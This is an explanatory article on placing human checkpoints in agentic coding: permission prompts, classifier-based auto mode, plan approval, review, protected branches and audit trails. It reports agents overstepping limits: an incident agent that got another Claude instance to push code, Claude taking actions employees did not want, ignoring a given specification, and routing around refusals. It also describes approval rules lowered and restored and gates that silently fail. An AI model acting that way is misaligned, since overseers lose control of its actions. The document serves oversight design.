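# Human checkpoints in agentic coding: where to place them and how to find them in an audit trail

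## What is a human checkpoint in agentic coding?

In agentic coding, a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and uses development services until it has finished a task. A human checkpoint is a point where that work stops until a person decides whether it may continue. Software teams had checkpoints long before they had agents, such as having a colleague review a change before it joins the shared code or having someone sign off a release. An agent can now write, propose, comment on and merge a change within minutes, often under the name of the person who started the agent. A team that wants people to keep making some of these decisions must choose where to put checkpoints and make the software wait at them.

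A coding agent has two parts, a model and a *harness*. The model produces text, including requests to edit files or run commands, and the harness is the software that carries out those requests. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness: the loop that repeatedly calls the model, its tools, the context it receives, and the safety controls. In Anthropic's product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. This matters for checkpoints because the harness runs each command and can therefore hold it back. Anthropic tells users that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. For example, the model may not follow the instruction "Ask me before you touch the database", but a rule in the harness's settings can stop the command.

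### A refund limit on its way to production

At an invented company, the payments service lets support staff refund any amount. The payments lead wants refunds above £200 to need a supervisor's approval, and an engineer gives the job to an agent. The work has four parts. New code compares each refund with the limit. Tests confirm that a £200 refund goes through and a £200.01 refund does not. A *database migration*, a script that alters a live database, adds a field for the supervisor's name and puts pending refunds above the limit on hold. The limit is a deployment setting, a number that the service reads from its production configuration when it starts. This number is in pence, so £200 must be entered as 20,000. If someone enters 200, every refund above £2 will go to a supervisor, even though the code is correct and the tests pass.

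The engineer opens a *session*, one continuous run of the agent with its own instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle in which the agent gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats, sometimes through dozens of actions. Meanwhile, the harness writes every message, command and result to a file called the session's *transcript*. The process can stop and ask a person at six places between the start of the session and the day the limit takes effect.

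The earliest checkpoint is the *brief or plan*. The engineer's brief settles part of the scope, and a harness can also require the agent to submit a plan before it edits anything. According to Anthropic's glossary, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode can read, search and run exploratory commands, and then presents its plan for approval. A plan for the refund limit would show that the agent intends to hold pending refunds, which the payments lead never asked for and customers would notice. Rejecting the plan at this stage wastes a few minutes of work.

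While the agent is working, the harness can show a permission prompt for a *single command*, which runs only if the engineer allows it. When the agent tries to test its migration, an engineer who reads the prompt can check whether the database address belongs to the test copy or the live service. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared in March 2026, the default was still a prompt before every file write and shell command. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions instead of the engineer and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in this mode, so individual commands may run without a person reviewing them.

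The agent then saves its work as a *commit*, a revision that carries a hash computed from its content and history. It opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its commits into another branch of the code, and a reviewer can judge the *finished diff*, the full set of lines added and removed. When GitHub's own coding agent did the work, the approval of whoever requested it does not count towards the number that a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so any required approval must come from someone else. By default, GitHub also holds back automated workflows on such a pull request until someone clicks a button to run them, because workflows can have access to secrets. The refund diff contains the code, the tests and the migration, but the number in the production configuration is stored elsewhere, so a reviewer will not see it even after reading every line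 of the diff.

*Merge* is the step that puts the change into the shared main branch. Teams usually make that a *protected branch*, which the platform allows to change only when set rules are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists rules that include a given number of approving reviews, from people with write permission or from a designated owner of the affected code, and *required checks*, which are automated test runs that must pass first. Judging the diff and deciding to merge can be separate decisions. For example, the reviewer may find the refund code sound while the payments lead wants to keep it out until the Christmas returns are over. If the engineer has turned on automatic merging, GitHub merges as soon as the last requirement is met, without a person deciding when.

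*Deployment* puts the merged version into service. For the refund limit, that means running the migration on the live database, loading the new setting and starting the new code. This is the last chance for someone to notice the 200. Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows*, a training unit on governing agents, recommends explicit approval at this point from a role accountable for production. Some teams decide to deploy when they approve the merge. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) is a case study of merge records at Bashi AI, a London startup, written by the company's technical lead. A push to Bashi AI's production branch deploys automatically, so whoever lets a release merge into that branch has also decided to deploy it.

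The sixth place, which is off this path, is any *change to the rules themselves*, such as the number of approvals a branch needs or the commands a harness allows. By default, GitHub's branch rules do not apply to repository administrators, though a team can extend the rules to them. An agent with an administrator's credentials has the same exemption and can also edit the rules. Manji reports that on 29 September 2026 a script at Bashi AI set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. A checkpoint at the merge gives little protection if the agent can change the rules this way without asking.

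Few teams would want a person at all six. Microsoft advises putting people at merge, deployment and access to secrets, but not at analysis, formatting or routine checks. This advice isn't based on measurements, and it omits the plan, where the refund team had its easiest opportunity to object.

### Four things that resemble a checkpoint

If an agent posts "running the refund migration now" in the team's chat and carries on, it has only sent a *notification*. The right person may see it in time, but the migration does not depend on her answer. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) lists what a flag needs to be more than a notification: a named owner of the decision, supporting evidence, a verdict the owner can give, a paused piece of work, and an event that restarts it. Jarmak offers this as a design rule and reports no trial of it, but it is practical because a team can check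 the software for each item.

A *review after the fact* happens too late for the reviewer to refuse the change. If she first reads the migration the next morning, customers' refunds have already been on hold overnight. She can order a repair, and she may well find a fault to avoid in the next change. But if an action becomes irreversible at deployment, Jarmak writes, a later checkpoint "can only document the result".

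An *automated gate* stops the work without involving a person. Examples are the required check and the *hook*, a command of the user's own that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop. A hook that runs before an action can block it. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply-chain security for coding agents, describes how the model then receives the hook's message in place of a result, and the agent can retry with a corrected call. The payments team could use a hook to reject any command that contains the live database's address. Harness rules that deny a command have a similar effect, and they apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. All such gates can only test a condition that somebody wrote down beforehand, so no test in the pull request can settle whether £200 is a sensible limit.

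A human checkpoint needs both a blocking mechanism of this sort and a person's judgement, and either can fail. Jarmak separates *mechanical* gates, which block until a condition holds but may enforce the wrong condition, from *attentional* gates, which show evidence to a person who may click through without examining it. A gate that cannot change execution "records assent and nothing more", in Jarmak's phrase, however good the person's judgement is.

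The last source of confusion is the word itself, because some tools call a *saved state* a checkpoint. In Claude Code, it is a restore point that the harness creates at each prompt, without any human decision, so that the user can rewind the files. Restore points cover file changes, but not databases, deployments or other remote systems. According to Anthropic, rewinding also does not undo what a shell command did to a file unless Claude had already used its editing tools on that file. Rewinding the refund session would restore the old code on the engineer's machine but leave the customers' refunds on hold.

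### Authorisation, approval and execution

People use "approved" loosely to mean a decision, the record of a decision, or sometimes the fact that a change went through. In the refund example, a different party can be responsible for each. The payments lead looks at the plan and the test results and tells the reviewer that the limit may go in. This is the *authorisation*, a decision by someone with the authority to make it. The reviewer, who has read the code, presses the approve button on the pull request. This is the *approval*, a recorded statement of acceptance. The *execution* is the merge itself, which GitHub's software carries out a few minutes later when the required check passes, because the engineer had turned on automatic merging.

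The reviewer has also decided that the code is sound, but she has no say over refund policy. The approval is in her name, and the pull request doesn't include the lead's decision unless somebody writes it down. Authorisation, approval and merging can also each happen without the other two. The lead can authorise a change that nobody marks as approved, the reviewer can approve a change that the lead has never heard of, and a script with enough access can merge a change that was neither authorised nor approved.

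Auditors have reason to distinguish between these acts. SOC 2 is an audit framework under which service companies show how they protect customer data. Under its change-management criterion, as Manji summarises it, organisations should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Bashi AI was preparing for such an audit. Manji divided the process of merging a pull request into five steps: preparing the change, reviewing the code, deciding to accept it, submitting the approval and executing the merge. Pull requests approved and merged through the technical lead's account had at least partial evidence for every step except the decision. Agent sessions had submitted those approvals, some to relay Manji's decisions and others on their own assessment, but the entries on GitHub were identical.

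### The audit trail and separation of duties

An *audit trail* is the set of records that lets someone who was not present reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around a security-relevant transaction, from inception to result. For the refund limit, the trail would include the session transcript, the commits, the pull request with its reviews and test runs, the merge, the deployment log and the history of the branch rules. These records are stored in different systems and kept for different lengths of time. Claude Code deleted Bashi AI's transcripts after about 30 days, and the company's GitHub plan did not include the interface for reading the organisation's audit log. Manji had to piece together past changes to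 the rules from a change log and the surviving transcripts.

*Separation of duties*, applied to code, is the rule that no one person may both make a change and approve it. NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)* entry gives the general principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone, and its example is that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Similarly, an engineer who could approve their own refund code could quietly exempt one account from the limit. NIST also describes a two-person rule, under which any authorised user may take the first step and any *different* authorised user may take the second. Required review on a protected branch works much like this, with the author of the pull request taking the first step and the reviewer taking the second.

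GitHub can apply the rule at merge time by comparing the author's account with the approver's. An auditor working months later has only the trail to check for an approval that came before the merge and from someone other than the author. If the trail has a gap, the auditor can't tell whether the team followed the rule. Two names on the record are also weaker evidence that a person approved the change than they used to be, if an agent can submit an approval through a person's account.

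The people and agents whose actions an audit trail records should not be able to tamper with it. Under the separation of duties control in the US government's catalogue of security controls, staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions (reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page). Otherwise, someone who briefly lowered the number of required approvals could also delete the record of that change.

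## Do people stop dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

A person at a checkpoint can approve without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) explains why most individual and team customers would start in auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with a classifier. It reports that users had approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

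Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributed users' 93% acceptance rate for prompts to *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts.

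People who review each request carefully could still approve 97% of them. If an agent asks permission 100 times in an afternoon and 99 of the commands are harmless, an attentive engineer will approve those 99. The approval rate doesn't show whether she refuses the dangerous one, or why people approve the requests they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. To find out whether people stop dangerous commands, someone has to show them one and record what they do.

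### A dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it caused no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

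A tester and auto mode's classifier each judged all 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
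| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A split of 800 to 6 is far too lopsided to be due to chance. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check after the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that got past it, about 5%, so using both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous command was random. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures,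 because about 83% of testers who saw the command early approved it.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The study also didn't measure false alarms, so an unusable classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post partly fills this gap. The classifier version described there wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees.

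Another problem is that the testers were paid to work in a disposable environment and lost nothing if a command deleted it. The engineer in the refund example would have to explain to the payments lead why customers' refunds had stopped, so she has more reason to read the database address in a prompt.

There is some evidence that people with a stake in the outcome do refuse dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, including some that an employee had denied at the prompt. The classifier missed 17% of them. We can't calculate a success rate for people from this collection, because nobody knows how many similar actions employees approved without noticing. But Anthropic concluded that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August, after the tester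 study, it still recommended that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic claims that the classifier does better than a typical user clicking through prompts, but a careful engineer may not be typical.

Anthropic also compared real sessions, in which users did have something to lose. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action at least that harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

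This comparison is observational, because nobody randomly assigned users to a mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked closer to production systems, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall without any gain in safety. A harmful command in a manual session may also have run without anyone being asked, because a user's broad allow rule permitted it. Auto mode sets such rules aside. The gap is consistent with the tester study, but it doesn't measure how much harm the classifier prevented.

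The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with a plan more than with a prompt, but it doesn't show how often they catch a dangerous one. A plan describes the work in words before it starts and requires one decision instead of dozens. A user may still reject it because she prefers another library or forgot to mention a requirement. Nobody planted harmful plans and counted how many users caught them. In the refund example, the engineer could send the plan back over the name of a database field and never notice that it puts pending refunds on hold.

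### Experiments in which people refused more often

Two independent experiments asked related questions, although neither repeated Anthropic's design. In both, people refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of these seven but allowed 94% of the actions the task required, so they were distinguishing between the two kinds and not just refusing a lot.

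These participants had no real stake either, since they received $10 and the assistant could not touch a real account. So the lack of a stake can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers refused so little. Several other differences between the studies might matter. Yan described each action in plain language, showed each person at most 18 requests, and made more than a third of them excessive.

Yan's results also count against a simple fatigue explanation, in which fewer prompts would be enough to make people careful. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. These participants refused 54% of the excessive actions, slightly less than participants who decided on all 18 actions. A day of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to set in, so these results don't rule out fatigue over hundreds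 of prompts.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the approval prompt shows. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, and only the earlier copying makes the request forbidden.

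Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt with a short description, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered the rate to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People using it approved 24.2% of the forbidden requests.

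Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 points more. People also took longer to decide with the consequence interface (a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt) and approved fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, compared with 91.7%). Only 20 people used each interface, and the analysis was exploratory.

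| Study | People deciding | What they saw | Share of requests that were harmful or excessive | Share of those that people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A permission prompt with a command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
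| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | The consequence, with supporting evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The rows can't be ranked, because the people, the tasks and the kinds of harm differ. But the fourth column is a good reason not to expect refusal rates of 60% or 75% at work, because a person who sees a bad request every few minutes will start looking for the next one. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk where violations are rare. Anthropic's design, with one dangerous command per session, is closer to ordinary work in this respect.

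Ordinary prompts also tend to contain little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. A short command can hide its effect. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything written inside it. The refund engineer could judge "put pending refunds above £200 on hold in the live database" much more easily than the name of the script that does it.

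### Review of finished changes

Someone reviewing a pull request has more to work with than someone answering an approval prompt, because she can see the whole diff and the test results and can take an hour to study them. This helps only if a person reviews the change, and in public projects the record often shows no sign that anyone did.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review on 61.4%, comments only from automated agents on about 23%, and visible human participation on 15.9%. These figures understate how often people looked, because the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it.

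The rate was also low for code written by people, so many projects were already reviewing lightly. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

The kind of human participation differed between agent-written and human-written pull requests. Among reviewed pull requests, 25.2% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8.1% of the agent-written ones. Instructions to an agent, such as "fix the failing check", made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-written pull requests and 1.6% on human-written ones. A person who writes such a comment is involved in the change but may not have evaluated it. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or complexity of the changes. They also counted even "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, so their figures are weak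 evidence of how thoroughly people reviewed the changes.

Companies can require more review than public projects do, but they then need enough reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

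| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all of the extra work was therefore silent approvals. The record doesn't show whether a reviewer read the code carefully before approving it silently or clicked by reflex. Some of the fall in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

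He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is only weak evidence that quality held up, because these measures miss production incidents, code that becomes harder to maintain and defects that nobody has found yet. The company also adopted AI enthusiastically, with no limits on spending, so its experience may not be typical.

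Reviewers did scrutinise AI-written code. Allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, with no change in the number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a different finding by Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code. Both results suggest that this code takes people longer to review. If so, a team that doubles its output with AI needs more than twice the reviewing time to keep its old standard.

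Developers differ widely in how much of an agent's code they read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who still reviews every line and another who no longer reads much code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. It also cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents through instructions, plan approval and validation instead of reading the code line by line.

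### Should agents take over code review?

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that teams should stop requiring people to review most changes. The three-part argument draws on existing studies and includes no new data.

The first is that agents can do what teams want from code review. Monperrus lists four goals: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can read the diff along with the full files, their history and the tests, run the tests, and explain the change to anyone who asks. According to earlier studies at Microsoft, people were never as good at finding defects as the practice of code review implies. Reviewers' comments there were mostly about style, small improvements and questions of intent.

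The second part is that it makes no sense to have people check all the code that agents write. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors are hard to see in a diff, so reviewers approve changes that look right and pass the tests. As agents write faster, the review queue grows, and time pressure makes the reviews worse. The third part is that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, while each improvement in the agents reduces the number of defects that only a person would have caught.

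Monperrus therefore proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set risk threshold. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

The second part has the best support. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues for the claim that reviews of agent-written code become rubber stamps, but that paper predates coding agents. The company that He and colleagues studied is better evidence, because its reviewers fell behind and their extra approvals were mostly silent. Anthropic's testers show that a person can be formally in charge and still stop very little.

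The first part is much less well supported. Monperrus relies heavily on agents' success at fixing reported software issues, but those agents already know that something is wrong, while a reviewer has to notice it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports tests of reviewing itself. On one benchmark for source code, single AI tools found 20 to 32% of the known problems and four tools together found 41.5%. On another, the best tool found 73 to 77%. Monperrus suggests combining tools as one remedy for missed defects, which helped on the first benchmark but still left more than half of the problems unfound. Monperrus also concedes that similar models may share blind spots when they write and review code, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside a change.

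The same paper reports a more troubling result for instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a repository. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole repository raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. They did best on outdated instructions, which they could check against something explicit, but even there they found only 6 to 7%. According to the paper, the remaining concerns depended on background knowledge that developers hadn't written down. The results for ordinary code are far better, but code often depends on unwritten knowledge too.

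Monperrus accepts that people should handle changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given". The best reply is that these changes are hard to find, because an agent that hasn't been given a requirement has no reason to report uncertainty about it. Suppose the payments lead never intended to hold refunds that customers had already requested, but nobody wrote this down. A reviewing agent would find that the migration matches its description and passes its tests, and would approve it. Escalating only when the agent is uncertain would miss this change, so a team also needs rules, fixed in advance, that send certain kinds of change to a person however confident the agent is.

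The reply doesn't justify requiring human review of everything, because a hurried colleague who approves without comment wouldn't have caught the held refunds either. Where the reply does apply, the team needs a reviewer who knows what the change is for and has time to think about it. Even an agent that found every defect in the refund code could not give the payments lead's authorisation.

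## Which steps should wait for a person?

Rules that send certain changes to a person, however confident the agent is, have to rest on something the team knows before the work starts. A command's name isn't enough, because the command that runs the refund migration is harmless on the test copy of the database but puts customers' money on hold when run on the live one. Cursor's *auto review*, which explains how the company's coding tool screens actions, similarly ties risk to how an action relates to the user's request and to the consequence of being wrong. A team can estimate that consequence with four tests.

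### Four tests for a step

An agent rarely needs a person's permission for an action that someone can undo. Version control keeps earlier versions of the project files an agent edits, so Anthropic's auto mode allows those edits without even a classifier check. Restarting a service is often as easy to reverse. Jarmak contrasts it with replacing a credential, which cuts off programs that still use the old one and may lock out the operators who would have to repair the damage. Restoring data also may not undo every effect. A second migration could release the held refunds, but customers would still have waited for their money.

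An action can also do harm outside the agent's workspace (the files, branch and test systems it has for the task) without changing anything inside it. If an agent copies customer records to an outside address, the database stays intact, but nobody can get the copies back. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval before acting outside its workspace. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it does so when a command needs wider permissions than its sandbox gives, when the sandbox blocks a network request, and when an edit would fall outside the permitted folders. Routine actions inside the sandbox run without review.

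The third test is whether a step widens the agent's authority. A new credential or a looser branch rule may do no damage by itself, but it lets later steps skip their checks. An agent's authority also includes the other agents it can direct. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an incident-response agent that could only read production logs, write documents and post in company channels. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance, which could write code, and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught this. Nobody had widened the first agent's permissions, but its ability to post in channels had given it a route to production code.

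These three tests show whether a step needs a check. Whether a person should do the checking depends on what they will see. Few reviewers could judge a migration from a prompt that contains only the script's name. Reviewers could judge it from a report that the script, run on a copy of last night's data, put 412 refunds on hold and that the reverse script released them all. Jarmak recommends this kind of rehearsal for migrations. If a team can't give a person enough information to judge a step, another prompt won't help. The team should move the decision to the plan, split the step into smaller ones, or keep the agent from doing it.

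None of the tests depends on how well the agent has behaved so far. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says that safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents receive more access. A clean record is evidence only about likelihood, and it is weak evidence when failures are rare. An agent that fails once in every 100 live migrations still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure. A record with one kind of action also doesn't carry over to another, so hundreds of clean restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace credentials. Jarmak therefore proposes widening an agent's authority one kind of action at a time, while always requiring a person to authorise irreversible actions that could do wide damage, whatever the agent's record.

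### The refund limit, step by step

| Part of the change | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and plan | Wait for the payments lead | Only the lead can say whether the limit covers refunds that customers have already requested, and a plan takes minutes to redo |
| Editing code, tests and the migration script in a branch | Allow | Version control can restore the files, and nothing leaves the workspace |
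| Running tests and the migration on the test copy | Check automatically that the address is not the live database | The test copy is disposable, but the same command would do harm elsewhere |
| Merging into the main branch | Check automatically that tests pass, then wait for a reviewer who knows the refund code | The diff is complete, and a fault in payment code can cost money before anyone notices |
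| Running the migration on the live database | Wait for the payments lead, who sees the rehearsal result | Customers lose time that nobody can give back |
| Setting the limit in production | Check automatically for implausible values, then wait for the payments lead, who sees the limit in pounds | Both 200 and 20,000 are valid numbers, and neither appears in the diff |
| Starting the new code | Check automatically, and restore the old version if errors rise | The team can reverse this in minutes once the lead has accepted the migration and the setting |
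| Changing branch rules or the agent's permissions | Wait for someone who is not working on the change | The agent could otherwise remove every other checkpoint |

When no rules change, people make three decisions here, on the plan, the merge and the release. At the release, the payments lead can consider the migration and the setting together. Preloop, which sells approval software, splits a migration at the same point in its *Claude Code* documentation. The agent can generate the migration file without approval, but a person must approve it before it is applied.

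Choosing which changes need review by the part of the system they affect is safer than choosing by size. cubic, which sells automated code review, lists small configuration edits, documentation and test-only changes as candidates for automatic approval. A change to the refund limit is a small configuration edit, but two missing zeros would send nearly every customer's refund to a supervisor. tianpan.co's *codeowners for the fleet* (2026) proposes full team review for billing, migrations and security-sensitive code, regardless of the track record of the person sponsoring the agent's work.

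The wording of the request matters too. Jarmak recommends asking a question about the evidence instead of "Have you reviewed this?", which anyone can answer with a click. For the setting, the release form could ask, "What is the largest refund that support staff can make alone?" An approver who reads 200 pence and has to answer in pounds would probably notice if the amount was wrong. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which measures that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. People gave the most effective measures the worst ratings, so a team should keep such questions for the few steps that need them.

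### What the person at the checkpoint needs

A well-placed checkpoint achieves nothing if the person there can't control what happens next. Jarmak takes four conditions for effective control from a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024):

- *Causal power*: the person can stop or change this exact action.
- *Epistemic access*: they can get the evidence they need to understand the action before it takes effect.
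- *Self-control*: they can decide without a forced default or an impossible queue.
- *Fitting intentions*: they expect to look for the risk in question and are prepared to do so.

A security specialist who checks the refund diff for leaked passwords might meet the first three conditions and still miss a wrong limit because she wasn't looking for one. Sterz and colleagues haven't validated the framework by experiment, so it works better as a checklist than as a score.

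Jarmak's own approval queue, which was meant to hold actions that an agent was not permitted to take alone, failed on causal power. An audit found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, and that commands could run without the validation the gate should have enforced. The system could report that an approval existed while letting the action bypass the person. Another of Jarmak's controls, a hook that required a reproducible failure before any code change, stopped enforcing this when a program it needed was missing. Two cases from one author don't show how common such faults are, but neither would appear in a diagram of the workflow.

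To find them, Jarmak recommends rejecting an action in an isolated environment, cancelling one, letting one time out, removing each component the gate depends on, and trying other routes to the same effect. The other routes are important because a refused agent often keeps working. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic described auto mode as blocking risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". Often the other route is harmless, such as using the test database. But if an engineer refuses the migration script, the agent may make the same change with direct database commands, so a refusal has to block the effect by every route, not just the one command.

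Organisations often assume that these conditions hold. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 policies with research on how people work with computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight the policies prescribed. Jarmak concludes from this that the organisation introducing the automation should have to prove that its reviewers can do their job. Jarmak also points out that code reviewers are in a better position than many officials, because they can read the exact change, run tests and delay the merge. Green's conclusion applies more closely to someone answering a one-line permission prompt.

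### Five arrangements compared

*A prompt for every command* can catch a visible mistake just before it happens, such as a test aimed at the live database. It can't show what a script will do once it runs, and people who approve 97% of prompts may not be reading them. Prompts also slow the work. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 16 seconds for a conventional prompt. At that rate, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes, and the agent would also have to wait whenever the engineer was away.

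*Automated screening with escalation* removes most of those interruptions. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) describes a reviewer model that blocks destructive actions and those that would leak private data, search for credentials or weaken security. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if policy allows, high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. Screening misses harm that depends on an unwritten requirement, such as holding refunds that nobody meant to hold. Most actions wait only for the model's answer, but false alarms can again leave many waiting for a person. Jarmak calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 needless escalations per million harmless actions.

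*Plan approval* catches the wrong scope while it is still easy to correct, and it delays the agent only before work starts. However, the agent may not follow the plan. MacIver (2026), who works on the software-testing library Hegel, gave Claude a detailed specification for a communication protocol. Claude judged it too complicated and sent every message through the channel meant for control messages. To catch such departures, Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends saving the approved plan with the code and comparing the finished diff with the plan. Under the playbook, engineers can approve routine plans, but higher-risk ones go to a technical lead or architect, which makes the wait longer.

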